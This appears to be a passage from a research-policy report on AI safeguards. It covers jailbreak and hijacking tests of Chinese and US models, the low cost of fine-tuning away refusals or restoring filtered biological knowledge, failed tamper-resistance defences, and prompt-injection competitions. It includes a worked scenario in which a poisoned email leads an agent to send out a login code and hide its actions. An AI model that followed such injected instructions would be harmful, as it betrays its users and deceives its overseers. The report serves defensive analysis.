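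This fits the view that robustness depends on what a provider chooses to work on, but it is weak evidence. Companies choose what to include in their technical reports, and they can write about safety without spending much on it. Chang and colleagues also describe the link as an inference, and they may have drawn it after seeing the scores. Meta described steps against malicious fine-tuning, yet its model was the second easiest to attack in conversation.

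Google's low figure may be due to Gemma 3-1B's small size rather than Google's emphasis on safety. A model with only a billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as harmful. Single-message attacks succeeded more often against it than against the models from Z.ai, Microsoft, OpenAI and Alibaba, which is hard to explain if that emphasis had made it unusually robust.

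### Why GLM-5.2 did better

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not with Z.ai's earlier models, so its results don't show that Z.ai improved. Cisco's study suggests that Z.ai was already ahead of DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025. Z.ai had published safety test results for GLM-4.5 that showed strong performance in some categories and what it called "room for improvement" in others.

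Z.ai wasn't rich when it trained GLM-5.2. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, after it had doubled every year since 2022. The illustrative $10 million defence programme from the section on Anthropic's classifiers would have used almost a tenth of that. But Z.ai could easily have afforded cheaper measures. The $150,000 that Anthropic paid in prizes for its 2025 bounty programme and public demo would have been about 0.14% of Z.ai's revenue. Z.ai also had access to capital, having listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to about $65 billion by July.

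The results fit this budget reasonably well. A company can train a model to ignore public hijacking attacks and refuse openly malicious requests without paying to run a classifier on every query or employ a team to monitor accounts. Distinguishing a criminal's exploit work from a defender's is harder and may require verifying users. Z.ai may have paid for the training but not for the more expensive protections. If so, a provider with a hundred million dollars in revenue can afford protection against the most common attacks, and budget doesn't fully explain why providers of similar size lack it.

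Incentives may also explain why GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking and much worse on biology and exploits. Z.ai promotes the model for coding and long tasks, in which an agent may read files and web pages that an attacker has tampered with. The victim of a hijacking is then often Z.ai's own customer, while help with a pathogen or an exploit usually harms other people. Z.ai may therefore have spent most on preventing the failures its customers would notice.

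But incentives don't explain the results for DeepSeek and Moonshot well. Developers build agents on their models too, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models it tested. Evidently, either protecting customers doesn't motivate every company enough, or some companies are better at it. Incentives also don't explain why GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious hacking requests, since paying customers would hardly care if it didn't. Chinese rules on AI services or the developer's concern for its reputation may have played a part.

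We can't choose between these explanations without knowing what Z.ai did. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. It may still have run tests, since many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests, as Colville observes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Tests of the next Chinese models have focused on hacking. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. This finding is harder to dismiss as American trade policy because a British agency took part. But the agencies ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot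 hosted the model, so the results don't cover jailbreaks, hijacking or biology.

Missing safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, but the testers switched off the system-level filters that restrict users' access to this capability in the public versions.

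Z.ai took more visible precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme, which Baptista and Chen describe. Anthropic similarly limits Mythos to vetted organisations.

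The precautions had little visible effect on the model people can download. The security research company Irregular gave the official release 13 simulated attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found that relatively simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but Irregular's result also suggests that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak.

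NIST has called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimates that it is about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. Its trusted-access programme may work well on its own servers, where it can check who is asking. Z.ai would have had to build any restriction on the downloadable model into the weights, and Irregular found no sign of one in its 13 scenarios.

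## Defending a model whose weights are public

Developers that publish their weights, such as Z.ai, lose control over the downloaded copies. Refusal training may stop a casual user, but a determined one can remove that training cheaply, run the copy without filters, and keep the copy after the developer withdraws the model.

Before release, developers can also test how dangerous the model could become, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or train it to resist tampering. Testing and data filtering help, but neither stops a capable attacker for long. Training against tampering has mostly failed when outsiders tested it.

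### The cost of removing refusals

Refusal training mostly affects whether a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can therefore undo it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples), without teaching it new knowledge. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1%. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have since tampered with several newer models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls removing refusals "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

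Most misusers don't have to pay to remove a model's refusals themselves, because one person can do it and post the result for everyone else. The developer can't patch or recall those copies. Spending on refusal training therefore gives an open-weight developer little protection against determined misuse.

Guerra points out that an attacker with a model stripped of its safeguards would still have to obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, and release it. This is less reassuring for hacking, where a working exploit may be most of what the attacker needs.

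### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

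OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach "High", a level of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model rated High in biology gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The team compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

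The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. The hacking version scored below o3, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

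The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk, because the other open-weight models didn't get the same malicious training. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the team may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They used simple tools and fairly small training sets, and they didn't restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

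The larger problem is that such a test can only show that a model is weak enough to release, and does nothing to protect a model that fails. OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology a month earlier, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. They also warned against considering only the risk a model adds to what is already available. If each new release scores 3 points above the last, ten releases add 30 points, even though each increase looks small.

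A full test of this kind could be expensive for a smaller developer. A million dollars of computing would have been about 1% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Removing the model's refusals and rerunning existing capability tests would cost far less, so a small budget is a poor reason to skip testing altogether.

### Filtering the training data

An attacker can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, a keyword filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, over 8% of the total. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier,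 which put the harmless ones back.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

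Models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Attackers can undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Data filtering therefore suits businesses that adapt a model for their own use and don't want to remove its safeguards by accident.

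However, the filter didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it, and the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. They note that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

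Ten thousand steps is also cheaper than it sounds. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, C is about 13 exaFLOPs, where an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such run at about $50, if the attacker already has suitable data. With the same number of tokens, a model ten times larger would cost about $500.

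Almost any developer could also afford the filter. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which comes to roughly $11,500 at $4 per processor-hour. Its classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. That share would be even lower for a larger model, since the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the model's size. However, a developer has to decide to use the filter before training starts.

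Removing only some of the hazardous material from training data may do little to limit what a model knows. OpenAI filtered some of this material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. O'Brien and colleagues report that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A developer's statement that it filters its data is therefore weak evidence that its model lacks hazardous knowledge.

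### Filters for protein models

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, whose developers typically publish the weights. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In October 2026, AISI summarised its study of filtering in these models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

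For that study, Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data with those proteins filtered out. As the models grew, both groups improved equally at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% interval 13% to 60%). Most of this gap came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families were hardly affected.

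A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. For the models with 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives discarded 42 times as many entries as removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, but increased the loss in predicting viral sequences by a factor of only 1.6.

The researchers then measured how much computing it took to restore the lost performance. The dollar figures below use their assumptions about the price and efficiency of H100 processors.

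| Parameters | Computing to restore performance (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The cost rises somewhat faster than the model's size. If the trend from the smallest to the largest model in the table continued, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000. This is a long extrapolation from three sizes with one training run each, but it suggests that size alone won't make the attack too expensive for a small group.

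The study is also limited because it measured how well models predict viral proteins, not how much they would help an attacker. The models trained for less than a third of the usual number of steps, and the effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped. The reported costs don't include finding the data, most of which is public in this field.

Researchers got a similar result with Evo 2, a genome model, restoring its filtered abilities in under an hour on one processor, according to *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025). Such attacks still require some skill in machine learning, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding agents may help people who lack it. In addition to filtering, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

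### Training against tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for instance by simulating an attack during training and teaching the model to withstand it. If this worked, a developer could publish a knowledgeable model with less worry about how people might modify it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model damaged by tampering might agree to harmful requests without giving useful answers. They rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under its most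 damaging attack.

Papers introducing these defences often claimed that they resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers found that even the best lasted only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that the inventors tried too few attack settings. Even if each setting had only a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 40 independent settings would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

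An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simpler, well-known attacks raised the success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Developers may find better methods, though Guerra doubts they will ever achieve real tamper resistance. Until a defence has held up against outside testers, a developer shouldn't treat it as a reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

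### What models give away without an attack

Some people are willing to alter a model or find an altered copy, but others will simply ask the original for help. In a 2026 pilot benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, sent single prompts about terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

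The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. About a third of all answers gave help beyond what a web search would have found. The models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful aim, but with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Closed models weren't consistently safer. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had the best results. Two of the open-weight models were versions from which other people had already removed the safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

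These two models also lower the average. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of requests. The pilot has only about 90 answers per model, so a model's measured refusal rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Four closed models are also too few for a general comparison with open ones. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. It used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably get more help than these figures suggest.

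Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. It said it knew of no developer that had done this for a major open-weight release, but OpenAI had published a test of this kind for gpt-oss a year earlier.

### Recorded misuse

Terrorists use AI models, but it is much less clear how often they use open-weight ones. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI model gave practical assistance. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Those totals don't separate private copies of open-weight models from hosted services.

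The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on University of Cambridge research about the militant group Boko Haram, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including combat operations and designing explosive devices. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the militants may have used its website or app rather than the weights. The Russian-language forum discussions about jailbreaking GLM-5.2, mentioned in the previous section, show that hackers are interested in an open-weight model, but don't show what they have done with it.

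None of these accounts describes attackers who switched to a weaker model after a well-defended one refused their requests. The Boko Haram case suggests that some attackers keep using well-defended products even when a weaker one is available, perhaps because those products are convenient or still answer enough questions.

The lack of recorded cases of people moving from a hosted chatbot to a model stripped of its safeguards on their own computer is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. A closed provider can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such logs for a private copy.

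SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that closed models are around four months ahead. This is a fair objection to relying on closed safeguards for lasting protection, but four months is still useful time to adapt. The objection also depends on attackers being able to switch easily. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a host willing to run it without filters, which may deter an impulsive or poorly organised attacker.

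### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models also have large benefits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern them, credits them with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools. In research on safeguards, for example, Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering because they had the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference. Outsiders can't do such work on a closed model unless its provider gives them special access.

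Another benefit is that an organisation running its own copy doesn't depend on a provider that might raise prices, change the model or withdraw it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access to that model overnight. Someone running GLM-5.2 on their own servers can't lose it this way. Open weights also let many companies host the same model and compete on price, which makes it harder for a few large providers to control the market.

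Privacy is harder to reconcile with safety. A hospital can run an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to anyone, while a closed provider may want to keep records of conversations to detect misuse. But the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on private copies, so it can't offer the hospital this privacy without also letting people misuse the model unmonitored.

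Openness can also help defenders. GLM-5.2 will write exploits that security staff need and that filters on closed models sometimes block, though it will also write them for criminals. The argument for openness is weaker in everyday biology. In SecureBio's test, almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. Scientists mainly need a less restricted model for specialised work, which filters are most likely to block.

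When a model adds little to what attackers can already do, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss, these benefits make a strong case for releasing it. The case weakens as a model's dangerous abilities grow, because the developer can't take the weights back if it misjudged the risk.

### Safeguards that honest users keep

Removing a safeguard is only a threat if the person running the model wants it gone. A shop that builds a customer-service agent on an open-weight model wants the agent to ignore instructions hidden in an email, so it has no reason to remove the model's resistance to hijacking. The attacker is an outsider who can't alter the shop's copy. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist such hidden instructions, and that training protects every deployer who leaves it in place. Refusal training also helps the shop by making it harder for customers to get the agent to say something harmful.

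Publishing the weights still makes hijacking somewhat easier, because attackers can practise on an identical copy and some deployers won't install the developer's fixes.

Deployers can also weaken these protections by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Resistance to hijacking also comes from training, so fine-tuning may weaken it too. A business that adapts an open-weight model should test the adapted version for hijacking, because the developer's published results apply only to the original.

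## Agents built on cheaper models

A shop that runs its customer-service agent on a cheaper model can see the saving on its monthly bill, but not how much more often attackers will hijack the agent. Recent tests suggest the difference can be large, but depends more on who made the model, and how recently, than on the model's size. A deployer can reduce the risk by changing the software around the model and limiting what the agent may do.

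### From a poisoned email to a leaked login code

Suppose a small company lets an agent search, read and reply to messages in its shared inbox. An attacker has an employee's password but not the login code that goes with it. The attacker sends an email that looks like a routine note from a supplier but also contains instructions for the agent.

The next morning an employee asks for a summary of the unread mail. The software around the model fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input along with the employee's request. If the model treats the attacker's text as part of its job, it searches the inbox for a recent login code, emails it to an outside address and then writes the summary. CAISI used the same goal, sending a two-factor code to a stranger, in its early hijacking tests.

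The model could stop the attack by recognising that it should not follow instructions in a supplier's email. Models learn this resistance in training, and it is never complete. Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing such attacks is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones.

The surrounding software can try to stop the attack by scanning the email before the model acts on it and checking the outgoing message before it leaves. Anthropic does both in some of its products, using probes that scan incoming text for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The software can also prompt the employee to confirm any message to a new address.

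Narrow permissions work even if the model and the software both fail. An agent that can draft replies but not send them can't email the code, even if the attacker persuades the model to try. The company could also keep login codes out of the shared inbox, or let the agent write only to existing contacts. Unlike a probe, which fails some of the time, a missing permission blocks every attempt, as long as no other tool lets the agent send data out.

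### The 13-model competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week hijacking competition with CAISI, AISI and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

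The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used office and shopping tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The participant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or web page. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, they had to get an agent checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

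Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point, which a real attacker usually can't, but they couldn't adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation. The organisers also asked providers to turn off any filters around their models. The results therefore describe the models more than the products built on them.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
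| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The other eight models, from OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, fell between the two, with OpenAI's among the more robust. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users judge a model's risks before adopting it.

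A 0.5% success rate understates the risk from a finished attack, because it includes the failed attempts people made while searching for one. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker can send a finished attack to many companies. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) also warns that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, though the rate doesn't apply to most of them because they aren't attacks.

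The organisers also tested every model against 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded. These worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had broken the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

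This asymmetry hurts deployers that use weak models, because attacks developed against almost any model may work on their agents. A deployer that uses a robust model is mainly exposed to attacks developed against that model or a similarly robust one. The evidence for the strongest attacks is thin, though, because only 44 of them came from Opus 4.5 and a few skilled participants made most of the competition's successful attacks.

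Capability again explained little of the variation in attack success. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA, the science exam AISI used for its own comparison, was −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of that variation. With 13 models, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

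### Size against provider

Among the three Claude models in the competition, the more capable ones were more robust. This is weak evidence that a cheaper tier is always riskier, because the differences were small and Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning on while the other two ran with it off. Newer tests give a better comparison. Providers usually charge less for their smaller models, so the difference in robustness between a provider's larger and smaller models roughly shows how much robustness a deployer gives up by choosing the cheaper one.

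Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a later Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. It also reports tests in which attackers adapted to the models. Some of these tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* also compare open-weight models.

| Test | Higher-tier model | Lower-tier model |
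|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 tries | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Claude Sonnet 5: 5.9% |
| Same benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 5: 0.56% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.31% |
| Operating a computer, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 5: 0.54% | Claude Sonnet 5: 2.25% |
| Web browsing, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 5: 3.70% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.93% |
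| *AgentCanary*, one type of attack | Qwen 3.5-397B: 24.9% | Qwen 3.5-35B: 27.1% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, one fixed attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 0.9% | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 17.9% |

The tests differ too much to compare one row with another. Within rows, the cheaper tier did worse in five cases and better in two. The larger Qwen model has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but their results differ by only about two percentage points. The most capable Claude model in the browsing test, Mythos 5, was among the easiest to hijack, at 29.7%. Size doesn't have a consistent effect, so a deployer can't assume that a larger model will protect its agent.

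The provider matters more than the model's price. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5 was more than three times as robust as Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, although it tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services. Anthropic may also have learned from earlier rounds, because Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that broke their own models.

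Tests from outside Anthropic support the same conclusion. On *INFUSE* (2026), a hijacking benchmark that includes several small models, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which the attacker hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 12 of 20 trials and Claude Haiku in none. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its age may explain part of the gap.

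Paying for another provider's flagship model can even make an agent easier to hijack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested whether agents doing legal work could be hijacked to, for example, redirect confidential emails or alter court filings. Attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, but 26.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6.

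An agent's resistance to attack also depends on what it reads, not just on which provider made its model. In *LivePI* (2026), overall attack success rates were almost the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%), the open-weight GLM-5 (27.8%) and GPT-5.3-Codex (27.2%). Attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks hidden in local documents never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 but worked half the time on GLM-5. A company whose agent handles documents would learn little from a test that used only email.

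A model's age can matter more than its tier. In the browsing test, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, released about two months later. In the 13-model competition, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier. A deployer that stays on an old model to avoid the work of switching may therefore give up more security than one that moves to a newer, cheaper model.

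Deployers will struggle to make these comparisons from providers' own documents. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and other services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, which is how a hijacker would reach an agent.

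### When a cheap model does as well as an expensive one

Some inexpensive models now resist the best-known attack almost perfectly. Reflection, the developer of Beam, planted one fixed message in the material that agents read and tested 11 open-weight models on two sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash, didn't follow the attacker's instructions in any of about 1,500 episodes. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 followed them in at most 0.2% of episodes on either set. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained to resist hidden instructions, followed the attacker's instructions in 32.5% of episodes on one set and 38.6% on the other.

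A result near zero shows that a model resists this particular public attack, but a determined attacker might still succeed. When CAISI tested a Claude model from 2024, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI staff then developed attacks for that model, and the best one worked 81% of the time. Similarly, the fixed message worked on Beam only about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's automated attacker, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, eventually hijacked it in most scenarios.

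A weak model can also look safe because it performs tasks poorly. In the legal tests, attacks succeeded only 30.9% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, less than half the rate for GPT-5.2, because it could take in less text at once and missed some of the planted instructions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a low hijack rate in Reflection's tests, but on one of the two sets it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks. Deployers should therefore check how much useful work a model does as well as how often attackers hijack it. Even a model that resists hijacking can complete fewer tasks under attack, as Haiku 4.5 did in *INFUSE*, where its completion rate fell from 75% to about 53%.

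A few lines of text may be the cheapest way to make weaker models harder to hijack. Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to treat everything it retrieves as data and to take orders only from the user. On the first set of tasks, this cut the hijack rate from 17.9% to 0.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 32.5% to 5.2% for gpt-oss-120b. With the instruction, some models completed fewer ordinary tasks, by about five percentage points at most, and others completed more. Reflection used the same attack throughout, so an attacker who knew about the instruction might do better.

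More elaborate software can almost eliminate the measured differences between models. When Anthropic added its probes and action classifier to the browsing test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, although by the rule of three this is compatible with success in about 2% of similar scenarios. Some of Anthropic's products include these safeguards, but a deployer that builds an agent on a cheap open-weight model has to build or buy its own, which uses up part of the saving.

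### How many agents are exposed

Many companies are trying out AI agents, but it is less clear how much of the work goes to cheap models. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, cited by Dziemian and colleagues, 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents and 23% were expanding their use, but these figures aren't broken down by model. Download counts, such as the 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, are no better a measure, because one download may run on a hobbyist's laptop or serve a company's entire customer-service operation. Many deployers also use open-weight models through a hosting company without downloading anything.

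Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can hijack commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he used hidden instructions to extract personal information through Microsoft Copilot and to plant spyware-like instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In 2025 he published attacks on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and on Devin, a coding agent. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent is another example.

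All five products came from well-funded companies, so these cases show that the danger extends beyond cheap models and artificial tests. But the attacks were demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals hijack agents or how much victims lose. A count of reported thefts would probably be too low, because a successful attack can leave the user with an ordinary-looking answer, and a company that later finds a stolen login may never trace it to an email its agent read.

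### When the saving is worth the risk

Suppose that ten attacks reach a company's agent each month. A cheap model falls for 37% of them and a more expensive one for 4%, the rates at which DeepSeek's R1 and US models tried to send login codes in CAISI's 2025 tests. The company should then expect 3.7 hijacks a month with the cheap model and 0.4 with the expensive one. If the cheap model saves $5,000 a month, the two choices cost the same when the loss per hijack is

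S / (N × (p₁ − p₂)) = $5,000 / (10 × 0.33) ≈ $1,500.

Here S is the monthly saving, N is the number of attacks, and p₁ and p₂ are the hijack rates of the cheap and expensive models. If a hijack costs more than about $1,500, the cheap model is the worse choice. That is about 38 hours of staff time at $40 an hour, which a company could easily spend resetting accounts, checking what the attacker saw and informing customers.

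The number of attacks is the hardest input to estimate. With one attack a month instead of ten, the break-even loss rises to about $15,000. The calculation also assumes that both models face the same attacks. This may make the cheap model look better than it is, because attackers can break a weak model with methods that wouldn't work on a strong one.

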